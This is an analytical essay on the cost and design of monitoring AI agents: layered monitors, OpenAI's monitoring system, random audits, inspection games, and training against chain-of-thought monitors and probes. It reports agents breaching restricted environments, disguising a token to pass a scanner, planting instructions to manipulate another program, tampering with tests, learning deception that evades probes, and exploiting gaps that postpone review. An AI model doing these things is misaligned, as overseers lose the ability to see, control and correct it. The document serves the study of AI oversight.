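All these figures are based on the assumption that the full check is equally good at finding harmful actions the monitor flags and those the monitor misses. This assumption hardly matters when the full check's recall is 99%. Even if the one harmful action in 100 that the full check misses is always among the monitor's 20 misses, checking the flagged actions finds 80 harmful actions instead of 79.2.

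Suppose the overseer replaces the full check with an AI investigator that has a recall of only 80%. It might miss harmful actions regardless of whether the monitor flagged them, or it might miss exactly the same 20 as the monitor:

| | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions found among the flags | 64 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Harmful actions found by checking everything else | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

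If the monitor and the investigator make identical errors, the investigator confirms every harmful action the monitor flags, and its audits never find one the monitor missed. The overseer would conclude that both have 100% recall, although both miss the same fifth of the harm.

The investigator can also repeat the monitor's false alarms. If it wrongly judges 1% of harmless actions to be harmful and its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, it confirms about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. If it makes the same mistakes as the monitor, it confirms all of them. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because the harmless actions that trigger a monitor tend to look the most suspicious. A second check adds most when it uses evidence that the first one didn't have.

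### Adding a layer in between

An overseer can put a third check between the monitor and the full check. Suppose an AI reviewer costs 10 cents per flag. It sends the full check 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the other checks. The overseer can keep the monitor's original threshold or lower it. In this example, lowering it raises the monitor's recall to 95% and its false-alarm rate to 10%.

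| Design | Full checks | Total cost | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, then full check | 10,079 | $101,790 | 79.2 |
| Monitor, reviewer, then full check | 1,072 | $12,727 | 71.3 |
| More sensitive monitor, reviewer, then full check | 10,085 | $111,854 | 84.6 |

Adding the reviewer saves about $89,000 a week but misses 7.9 more harmful actions. It is worth adding if each missed action would do less than about $11,200 of damage. If they would do more, the overseer can use the reviewer to handle the false alarms from a more sensitive monitor. This setup finds 5.4 more harmful actions than the first design at about $1,850 each, far less than the $500,000 it costs to find one among the actions the original monitor didn't flag.

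If the layers' errors are unrelated, the recall of the whole system is the product of the layers' recalls, so four layers with 90% recall each would find only 66% of the harm. The first layer needs especially high recall because later layers only check the actions it flags. It can have a high false-alarm rate, since the next check still takes relatively few resources.

### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a description of a system built in this way. It has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Diario TI and NDTV Profit describe what each layer examines and what it passes on:

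| Layer | Evidence | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The agent's internal activations | Anything that looks concerning, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Model reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious cases |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's full history, the purpose of the task and the results of code run in isolation | Cases that may need action or further study |
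| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript compared with network logs and other system records | Cases that need a person |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes many false alarms. It takes the 5% sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample adds little detection. If the probes caught 90% of harmful cases, the sample would raise the share reaching the reviewer only to 90.5%. It can reveal what the probes miss, but only if the reviewer catches it.

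OpenAI sends the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, and reinforcement-learning runs for its most advanced models straight to the reviewer, without screening them with the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag too much of this activity to save any computing. The reviewer examines this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space in its context window, the text it can read at once. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

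Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an escape from an isolated environment, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. The forum discussion *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents* describes a case that seems to fall under alignment. An agent stuck in a repetitive conversation apparently concluded that its "user" was another AI and tried to manipulate it with planted instructions. The attempt had no effect because the "user" was a simple scheduled program.

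The first three layers use the agent's activations, reasoning and recorded actions, so they may share some errors. Layer 3 is the most independent. For example, the network log can show that an agent connected to an outside server even if the agent wrote nothing about it.

In August, OpenAI said its expanded monitoring used computing power equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference is the computing a model uses when it runs. The figure covered all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as all use of Astra. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing this was. The figure predates the October description, so the current system may use a different amount.

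Twenty percent is low compared with the computing needed to review every action separately. The reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew* used 4 to 8 times as much computing as the agent's own decisions, so reviewing just a 5% sample of actions would add 20% to 40%. Reading a whole turn at once takes much less computing because the reviewer doesn't have to start again for every action.

### How well the system works

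OpenAI says it tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. According to Diario TI, the company gives no detection rates. An overseer therefore has no detection rate from OpenAI to put into the escalation rule or compare with the example's 80%.

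The best-known evidence is OpenAI's replay of the July Hugging Face incident, which the misalignment monitors had not covered at the time. In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes staff alerted this early could have stopped the agents long before they reached any outside service. The replay used recorded activity, so it tested detection but not how people would have responded to the alert.

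Staff did notice one sign of trouble in July. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the agents left each other so many messages on an internal software service that it stopped working. Security staff investigated and restricted the service, but they didn't realise how much the agents were doing. OpenAI later said early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". An alert describing what the agents are doing would help more than an outage, but someone still has to interpret it correctly.

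The September alert is better evidence because it came from a live training run. It was raised within 15 minutes of a model reaching the internet through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that responders could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. This shows that the whole process can work, but one success can't establish recall. These figures also come from the company.

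Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion, and found gaps. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have escaped review, because the system didn't examine the points at which agents summarised their work. An agent could also postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to act without returning control to the user. Two settings controlled by the user's software could switch off monitoring for new agents.

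OpenAI says it has fixed most of these problems and is still working on one. The exercise was a pilot. The company could remove confidential information from the published summary, so there may have been other findings.

Audits can also miss actions that never reached the monitor. If 10% of actions in the example never reached it, and harm was equally common among them, the monitor's recall over all actions would fall from 80% to 72%. A random audit of the actions the monitor passed would still give an estimate of 80%, so the overseer has to draw the audit sample from an independent record of everything the agent did.

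### Layered classifiers for misuse

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also run probes before language-model reviewers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares the two designs. Anthropic's probes read all the model's layers and evaluate the user's request together with the answer to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probe reads a single middle layer and uses only the user's input to detect cyberattacks. Known methods of getting around safeguards worked more than 1% of the time against every defence Google DeepMind tested.

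In its paper on the system, Anthropic reports a 40-fold reduction in computing compared with running its larger classifier on every exchange. For example, the probes would achieve this if they used 1% as much computing as the larger classifier and sent it 1.5% of exchanges, for a total of 2.5%. This doesn't show that Anthropic's system uses less computing than OpenAI's, because Anthropic compares its system with the larger classifier, whereas OpenAI's 20% compares monitoring with the model being monitored.

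Both systems also address misuse, in which a person asks a model for something dangerous. The evidence is usually in the conversation, because the harmful product is the model's answer. When an agent exceeds its permissions, some of the evidence may be elsewhere, such as in a network log or the user's instructions from the day before. The savings show that screening can make monitoring much cheaper, but an overseer can't assume that the same probes would catch as large a share of harmful agent actions.

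### Delay and human attention

The $D$ in the escalation rule includes only damage that the check can still prevent. An alert 15 minutes into a 30-hour break-in comes early enough for a check to prevent almost all the damage, but an alert 15 minutes after an email has sent a customer's medical records to a stranger comes too late to prevent any.

The overseer has to hold an irreversible action until the check is finished, and the cost of waiting becomes part of $c$. If each flagged action in the example had to wait an hour, and an hour's delay cost $5, delaying harmless work would cost about $50,000 a week. Holding only the flagged actions that can't be undone would cost much less. The overseer can also reduce the number of irreversible actions an agent can take. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and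 relies most heavily on isolation and monitoring at that stage.

False alarms limit how quickly people can respond. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's top-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Alerts from training its most advanced models can page someone at any hour, but alerts from other activity page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. If an evaluation triggered an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody saw it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would be 63 hours, twice the warning time in the replay.

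An automatic pause would solve much of this problem. In August, OpenAI said a run would stop if staff couldn't clear an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web. At the end of October, Diario TI reported that the company was still working on this safeguard. For outside customers, the monitoring system can already pause a conversation, and it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Automatic pauses will also let some false alarms interrupt harmless work without anyone reviewing them.

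Even without emergencies, people can review only so many cases. If a $10 check takes an engineer ten minutes, checking the example's 10,079 flags takes 1,680 hours a week, or the full-time work of 42 engineers. OpenAI's March monitor sent people far fewer cases. Tarre describes roughly 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, or about seven a day, compared with 1,440 a day in the example.

If the overseer doesn't hire enough reviewers, each case gets less attention. The same thing happens when agents constantly ask their users for permission. The users still formally consent to each action, but they may have stopped reading the requests. For example, the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

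Suppose the example's overseer has only 180 hours of human reviewers' time a week, or about a minute for each of the 10,079 flags. If one-minute reviews catch no more than 13.6% of harmful actions, which was the Anthropic testers' overall refusal rate, the reviewers will catch about 11 of the 80. If the AI reviewer screens the flags first, the human reviewers receive only 1,072 cases and can spend ten minutes on each. They then catch about 71 harmful actions, over six times as many, even though the AI reviewer has wrongly cleared eight.

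## Random audits of an agent that responds to being caught

A random audit of 5% of the example service's unflagged actions finds only one harmful action a week on average, for about $495,000. The audit may be worth more if the agent changes its behaviour in response. An agent that can't tell which actions the overseer will pick faces the same 5% risk of being examined on every unflagged action, including the 940,000 or so that nobody examines.

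### Why a rare check can change behaviour

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a calculation. An offender compares the gain from an offence, $g$, with the loss from punishment, $L$, multiplied by the probability of detection, $d$. The offence doesn't pay if

$$d \times L > g.$$

If a bus ticket costs $3 and inspectors check 5% of passengers, any fine above $60 makes it unprofitable on average to travel without a ticket. The inspections influence all passengers, including the 95% who aren't checked. Doubling the fine has the same effect on this calculation as doubling the number of inspectors, and it costs the bus company much less.

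In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend studied a related problem called costly state verification. A borrower knows how much a project earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. If the lender must either always or never inspect a given report, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan, in which the borrower pays a fixed amount and the lender inspects only if the borrower reports earning too little to pay it. Borrowers have no reason to overstate their earnings, so only the low reports need checking. Townsend also found that inspecting some of these at random can be cheaper than inspecting them all.

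An overseer can use the same idea to decide which of an agent's claims to audit. The claim "I fixed the bug and all the tests pass" is like the borrower's low report, because the agent gains if the overseer believes it when it is false. "I couldn't fix the bug" usually needs no check, unless the agent has a reason to avoid the work.

### The inspection game

Becker's formula takes the probability of detection as given. In practice someone has to choose it, and how much they are willing to spend on audits depends on how much misconduct they expect to find. Economists call this an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two AI models. One does a task, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to send the result for a costly check. In the simplest version, the check is always right.

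| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Omega$ | The agent's extra gain from misbehaving | 1 |
| $r_A$ | The agent's reward if it passes the audit or nobody audits it | 10 |
| $r_M$ | The agent's reward if an audit exposes misbehaviour | −10 |
| $r_{\text{catch}}$ | The auditor's reward for exposing misbehaviour | 10 |
| $r_{\text{fp}}$ | The auditor's penalty for sending good work to be checked | 1 |
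| $r_{\text{audit}}$ | The auditor's cost for each audit | 1 |

If the auditor never audits, the agent gains 1 by misbehaving, so it always misbehaves. Each audit would then earn the auditor 10 − 1 = 9, so the auditor starts auditing everything. Now the agent loses 20 for a gain of 1 when it misbehaves, so it stops. But the auditor loses 2 on every audit of a well-behaved agent, so it stops auditing, and the agent has a reason to misbehave again.

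No fixed pair of choices satisfies both sides, but they can reach an equilibrium if each acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. The agent is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the extra gain, so

$$p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M} = \frac{1}{20} = 5\%.$$

The auditor is indifferent when its expected reward for exposing misbehaviour equals its expected costs. If $p_{\text{align}}$ is the share of work in which the agent behaves well, this means

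$$(1 - p_{\text{align}})\,r_{\text{catch}} = p_{\text{align}}\,r_{\text{fp}} + r_{\text{audit}},$$

which gives

$$p_{\text{align}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 82\%.$$

If the overseer increases the penalty so that the reward gap, $r_A - r_M$, doubles to 40, the audit rate falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. The aligned share stays at 9/11 because its formula doesn't include the agent's penalty. At the old audit rate, the heavier penalty would deter the agent completely, but the auditor would then find nothing and audit less, until misbehaving was worthwhile again. The political scientist George Tsebelis described this result, known as the paradox of penalties, around 1990.

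To reduce misconduct in this game, the overseer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising $r_{\text{catch}}$ to 100 increases the aligned share to 99/101, or 98%. The example service needs a much larger reward because 99.99% of its actions are already harmless. If each audit costs the auditor $10 and there is no extra penalty for checking harmless work, the auditor has to earn $100,000 per discovery for random audits to break even.

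Real behaviour doesn't follow the formula exactly. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment did make inspectors check less, but it also affected offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. Two models that learn from each other may also never settle at the equilibrium, because audits can keep rising after misconduct rises and falling after it falls. The researchers therefore suggest adjusting the rewards during training to keep the pair near the overseer's preferred outcome, where the agent behaves well and the auditor rarely has to act.

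### An experiment with two models

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a Python program for each problem or abstained. The auditor then either abstained or wrote one test that a correct program should pass and the solver's program should fail. The researchers had their own tests, so they knew which programs were correct.

Training lasted 80 rounds. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight reward tables for the two models, favouring tables that had recently given good results on separate problems. An undetected error counted as the worst result, and abstaining counted as better than a wrong answer. The researchers compared this method with three simpler ones, using the same number of training steps for each. Before training, 61.9% of the solver's responses were wrong programs.

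| Training method | Wrong programs after training |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, rewards adjusted each round | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Training with the adjusted rewards led to 52% fewer wrong programs than the best alternative. Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference may be luck.

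In the run with fixed default rewards, as in the inspection game, the auditor had fewer errors to find as the solver improved, and too little incentive to keep looking. In a test midway through training, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time. The default rewards gave the solver 0.1 points both for abstaining and for a wrong program that the auditor missed, so the solver lost nothing by guessing when the auditor abstained.

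Much of the improvement under adjusted rewards came from abstaining. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver gave wrong programs for 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under fixed rewards of 0 or 1, but it also solved fewer problems. It was good at choosing which problems to skip. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 99% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 85% of all the problems.

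Two of the three simpler methods gave no reward for abstaining, so the comparison may partly reflect that choice rather than the changing rewards. But a carelessly chosen reward for abstaining also fails, since a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 points for abstaining did so on 97.5% of problems. The experiment also tested for wrong code rather than harmful actions, and the auditor's single test was a fast, fallible check. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an auditor can stop auditing than that random full checks deter harm.

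### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox of penalties disappears if the overseer can commit to an audit rate in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a government agency or bank that pays people according to what they claim and can audit some of the claims.

In one of their examples, half the people are entitled to 1 and the other half to 2. Anyone caught making a false claim for 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the agency audits a share $p$ of the high claims, a person entitled to 1 gains by lying only if

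$$2 - 4p > 1,$$

or $p < 1/4$. At exactly a quarter, lying and honesty pay the same, so everyone might still lie. Just above a quarter, honesty is strictly better.

The researchers also assign a value to honest claims and a cost of 1 to each audit. If everyone lies at an audit rate of exactly a quarter, the agency's average benefit is 0.25 per person. At a rate just above a quarter, the benefit is almost 1.875. Auditing every high claim would also keep people honest, but the unnecessary audits would reduce the benefit to 1.5.

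If the penalty doubled to 8, the agency would need to audit only just over an eighth of high claims to keep people honest. In the inspection game, a heavier penalty also led to fewer audits, but the agent still misbehaved in two cases out of eleven. The agency does better because it keeps auditing even when it expects to find nothing.

Random audits are hard to sustain because, after months in which they find no misconduct, they are an obvious thing for a manager to cut to save money. The overseer can make this less likely by having software draw the sample at a fixed rate and by paying auditors for each proper audit instead of each discovery. Auditors paid this way could still do careless work. The economist David Rahman showed that an employer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation and checking whether the monitor reports it.

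The overseer also has to commit to auditing a share of claims rather than a fixed number. Suppose 1,000 people make claims in the example. If everyone is honest, 500 claim the higher payment, and just over 125 audits are enough. But if all 1,000 claim it, 125 audits cover only 12.5% of the claims, so lying is profitable. The agency therefore needs capacity for more than 250 audits, though it will normally use only half. This matters for AI agents because thousands of copies of the same model may discover the same shortcut at about the same time. A fixed team of auditors would then examine a smaller share of the suspicious work just as misconduct was rising.

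Finally, the overseer can announce the audit rate but must keep secret which actions it will audit. Auditing every twentieth action gives a rate of 5%, but an agent that noticed the pattern could misbehave on the other nineteen without risk. An agent can also tell which actions are audited if audits take place only during office hours or noticeably delay an action. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues propose that the auditor model send every answer it flags to a more reliable judge, while software sends the judge a random share of the others. The software selects these only after the answer and the auditor's verdict are final, so neither model can adapt to the selection.

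### Combining audits with a monitor

The example service's overseer can do something similar by giving every flagged action a full check and auditing a random share of the rest. Let $r$ now be the monitor's recall, $s$ the full check's recall and $a$ the audit rate for unflagged actions. A harmful action's probability of detection is

$$d = s\,[\,r + (1 - r)\,a\,].$$

With the example's figures and 5% audits, this probability is 0.99 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 80%. Deterring the agent then requires a loss about 1.25 times the gain. Without the monitor, the probability falls to 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5%, and the required loss rises to about 20 times the gain.

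On these averages, the audits seem to add very little. With the monitor but no audits, the probability of detection is 79.2% and the loss has to be 1.26 times the gain. Adding the audits reduces that ratio only to 1.25 and costs $495,000 a week, which few overseers would pay for so small a change.

But an average recall can mislead when the agent can choose what to do. Suppose the monitor catches all 80 of the week's harmful file deletions and none of its 20 data leaks. Its average recall is still 80%, but an agent that leaks data faces no risk at all unless the overseer audits unflagged actions. If the agent learned this, it could switch from deletions to leaks. The table shows how many audits it would take to deter a kind of harm that the monitor never flags:

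| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Audit rate needed | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1% | $500,000 |
| 100 | 1.0% | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 |

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) explains why overseers shouldn't rely too much on the very heavy penalties that look attractive in the last row. It studies institutions, such as lenders, that can check applicants' claims. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the loss, but the law and the applicants' own means limit how much they can lose. Checks also wrongly penalize some honest people. An institution that isn't harmed by these mistakes prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers more checks with milder ones.

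In that model, social welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to stop the cheating, because further audits only add false accusations. Suppose the example's full check wrongly condemned 1% of the harmless actions it examined. At a 5% audit rate, it would condemn about 595 harmless actions a week and about 80 harmful ones. An agent trained on these results would receive more than seven undeserved penalties for every deserved one, and might learn to avoid useful work.

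The overseer can also reduce the gain from cheating. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's examples, a loan applicant can fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2 or earn a real qualification at a cost of 0.6, and the penalty for getting caught faking is 2. Faking saves 0.4, so a detection probability of 20% is enough to deter it. The applicant fakes the figure when the probability is 5% and earns the qualification when it is 40%. If the qualification were impossible to get and the loan were worth 1, faking would gain the applicant 0.8 compared with giving up, so deterring it would take a detection probability of 40%.

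Similarly, a coding agent has the most to gain from faking a result when it can't fix the bug. Giving it some credit for admitting this reduces the incentive to fake, so the overseer needs fewer audits. Too much credit can lead the agent to give up on bugs it could fix, like the solver that abstained on nearly everything.

### Whether a model can be deterred

Becker's offender knows about the penalty and wants to avoid it. For a language model, the penalty is usually a lower reward in training, which changes the model's parameters and makes the behaviour less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" only in this sense and don't assume that a model thinks about rewards. If the overseer audits an agent after release but never uses the results in training or tells the agent about them, the audits can't change what it does.

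Training can also alter the size of the penalty. The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has a model attempt each problem several times and compares the rewards for those attempts. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward for the attempts from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model misbehaves in one of eight attempts, with the payoffs in the table above. That attempt's reward is 1 higher than the others' if nobody audits it and 19 lower if an audit exposes it. But dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in size, so the two cases change the model by equal amounts in opposite directions. With a 5% audit rate, training would encourage the misbehaviour 19 times for every time it discouraged it, and even a penalty of a million wouldn't help. An overseer who wants to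 combine rare audits with heavy penalties needs a training method that preserves the size of the penalty.

The agent may instead consider the risk of detection as it reasons. Telling it about incentives may not be enough to change its behavior. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models and 60 tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agents more compute raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%. These trials measured success rather than cheating, so a credible warning about audits might still deter some misconduct.

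An agent that does consider detection may also respond by hiding what it does, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised an access token to get past a scanner. In Becker's formula, the offender can't change the probability of detection, but a capable agent may be able to lower it. Deterrence works best when the agent has no easier way to avoid a penalty than behaving well.

Su models an agent that loses its later bonuses if a check exposes a failure. When the immediate bonus isn't enough to make the agent work hard, the threat of losing later ones works only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. An agent that starts every session with no memory or record has little to lose, so Su suggests letting agents keep a memory, a record and privileges that depend on past performance. But that could also give an agent a reason to conceal its failures or resist replacement, and Su accepts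 that designers would have to limit such incentives.

An overseer can't use a penalty to teach an agent not to do something catastrophic if the first offence is the catastrophe. The threat of a penalty also won't deter the agent if the offence would put it beyond the overseer's control. Penalties for smaller offences might teach the agent to avoid larger ones, but the overseer can't safely test whether they have. The overseer therefore needs a guard or a full check before any such action takes effect. This can be affordable if there are few of these actions. If only 1,000 of the example's million weekly actions could do irreversible damage, checking those 1,000 would cost $10,000 a week.

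### Whether companies buy too little verification

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer counts all the damage from a harmful action, but a company may count only its own losses. If a data leak in the example costs the company $20,000 and its customers $600,000, the total is above the $500,000 at which checking every unflagged action pays, but the company's own loss is far below it. Those harmed may also have no say in the monitoring, just as Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI monitored the agents that broke into its servers.

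*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies this problem across a whole economy. Each firm in the model gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values a score the owner doesn't care about, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the intended work. The more capacity the agents together divert to such scores, the higher the risk of a loss that affects every firm. A single firm is too small to change that risk noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution.

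In this model, people aren't necessarily better off if every firm spends more on verification. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, and the firms want to hire more people to work alongside them. Because the number of workers is fixed, wages rise and useful AI work earns less profit. Diversion then becomes relatively more attractive to the agents, which cancels out part of the benefit of the extra verification.

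In Pinter's model, firms that together move a small amount of spending from AI capacity to verification can reduce diversion and the shared risk without reducing useful production. This suggests that firms may spend too little on verification relative to capacity. A firm that made this change alone would bear the cost, while most of the reduction in shared risk would benefit others.

The result depends on strong assumptions, especially that agents value their firm's profit and adjust their behaviour when wages change. There is little evidence that current agents respond to wages. To gauge magnitudes in a simpler version of the model, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied fairly low diversion and little added danger from the shared risk. A regulator can't use those estimates to decide how much verification to require. The argument about harm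 to outsiders doesn't depend on them, since a company that ignores such harm will buy too few checks even if its agents never respond to a price.

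## What happens to detection when the agent is trained or selected against the monitor

The example service has so far used a monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions, however the agent behaves. A real monitor's recall also depends on the agent. It can fall when a process such as training or selection favours behaviour that the monitor passes, whether or not that behaviour is harmless. The overseer can start such a process without meaning to.

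An agent can adapt to a monitor through training, selection or awareness. In training, the agent earns less reward when the monitor flags it. In selection, the developers don't change the reward, but they train several versions of the agent and keep those with the fewest flags. Even if the developers do neither, an agent that knows about the monitor may take it into account.

Training usually puts the most pressure on an agent to evade the monitor, since it can reinforce the same behavior over millions of attempts. Selection is weaker but harder to avoid, because no responsible developer would ignore a monitor's alarms when choosing which version to release.

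### Why flags can fall while harm does not

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The number of harmful actions a monitor flags is the number that occur multiplied by its recall. The overseer sees only this product, so flags track harm only while recall stays the same.

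Suppose the example's overseer trains the agent to avoid flags, and the number of harmful actions flagged each week falls from 80 to 20. Several changes could produce that result:

| | Harmful actions | Recall | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| The agent behaves better | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| The agent's harm is harder to detect | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
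| Some of both | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |

In the last row, the agent does half as much harm as before, but more of it gets past the monitor, so an overseer who relies on flags to stop harmful actions would be worse off.

The monitor's own records can't show which row is correct. Even the number of flags hardly changes, because nearly all of the roughly 10,000 a week are false alarms. A random audit of 5% of the unflagged actions could show which row is correct over time, because it would find about one harmful action a month if the agent had only improved, and about four a week if its harm had only become harder to detect.

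### Penalising what the agent writes in its reasoning

The best-known experiment on training against a monitor appears in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI was training a reasoning model, of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, on coding tasks in which it had to make a project's tests pass. The model sometimes cheated by interfering with the tests instead of writing working code. GPT-4o monitored the model and caught far more cheating when it could read the model's chain of thought as well as its actions, because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat.

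OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the chain of thought. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, and it solved more tasks honestly. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. It could read only the chain of thought in this part of the experiment, and a monitor that also read the code changes might have caught much of what it missed. The models are old by now, but the experiment showed that a penalty can reduce cheating while making the remaining cheating much harder for the monitor to detect.

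OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of its most advanced models. But in 2026, the company built a system to search its past training runs and found that it had accidentally given chains of thought to some graders, the language models that score an agent's attempts. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

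Redwood Research reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it. OpenAI had compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also described experiments in which it deliberately trained on chains of thought. All but one of these applied training pressure to more samples than the accident had for any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

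The reviewer's main doubt was whether these tests could detect a small effect. If two graders with different instructions disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss a change in 1% of the scores. A rough calculation shows why 1% might matter. If training used ten trillion tokens and the graders could read the reasoning in 1.5% of it, the affected amount would be

$$1\% \times 1.5\% \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

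Even after this scaling down, the accident might involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines. Some kinds of reasoning may also change sooner than others. For instance, OpenAI had measured how confident the reasoning sounded, but the reviewer was more worried about rare mentions of misaligned goals.

Overall, the reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that training had taught the models to leave out such mentions. The review also depends on trusting OpenAI, because the company didn't publish everything needed to confirm its claims.

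Anthropic made the same mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic's published case for the safety of its models didn't rely much on reading their reasoning, so protecting it had not been a top priority.

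Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't fully protect it, because rewards for the final output can change the reasoning too. Developers also sometimes train new models on text written by older ones, which could pass on bad habits. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when a model's text differs too much from what the original model would have written. The model's reasoning matched its cheating in the run without the penalty, but not in the run with it. The penalty may have kept the reasoning looking like the original model's while the reward changed the actions, but two runs are too few to be confident of the cause.

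### Training against a probe

An activation probe is a tempting source of rewards because it uses little compute. Cundy and Gleave tested the effects of using one in training. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and used reliable labels for 5% of the data to fit a probe that detects deceptive answers. The probe then helped to label the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a deceptive answer that the probe detected earned −1, and a deceptive answer that it missed earned 2.

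If the probe's recall is $r$ and its misses are random, a deceptive answer earns more than a truthful one on average only if

$$2(1-r) - r > 1,$$

or $r < 1/3$. On that assumption, even a mediocre probe would make honesty pay. But a probe's misses usually follow a pattern. A model that tries many answers may discover a kind of lie that the probe rarely catches, just as an agent in the example could switch from file deletions to data leaks.

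The results depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers rather than the model's own new attempts, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. With GRPO, some models ended up deceptive more than 85% of the time while evading the probe, but training produced honest models if the probe's recall was high enough or the KL penalty was strong enough. The KL penalty helped because it kept the model close to the original, which was already fairly honest. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, the penalty may have hidden the cheating.

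Probes have also worked well as rewards. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to train the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to retract or correct its false claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could change its reward only by writing different text. Each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as one from a language model that looked up the facts.

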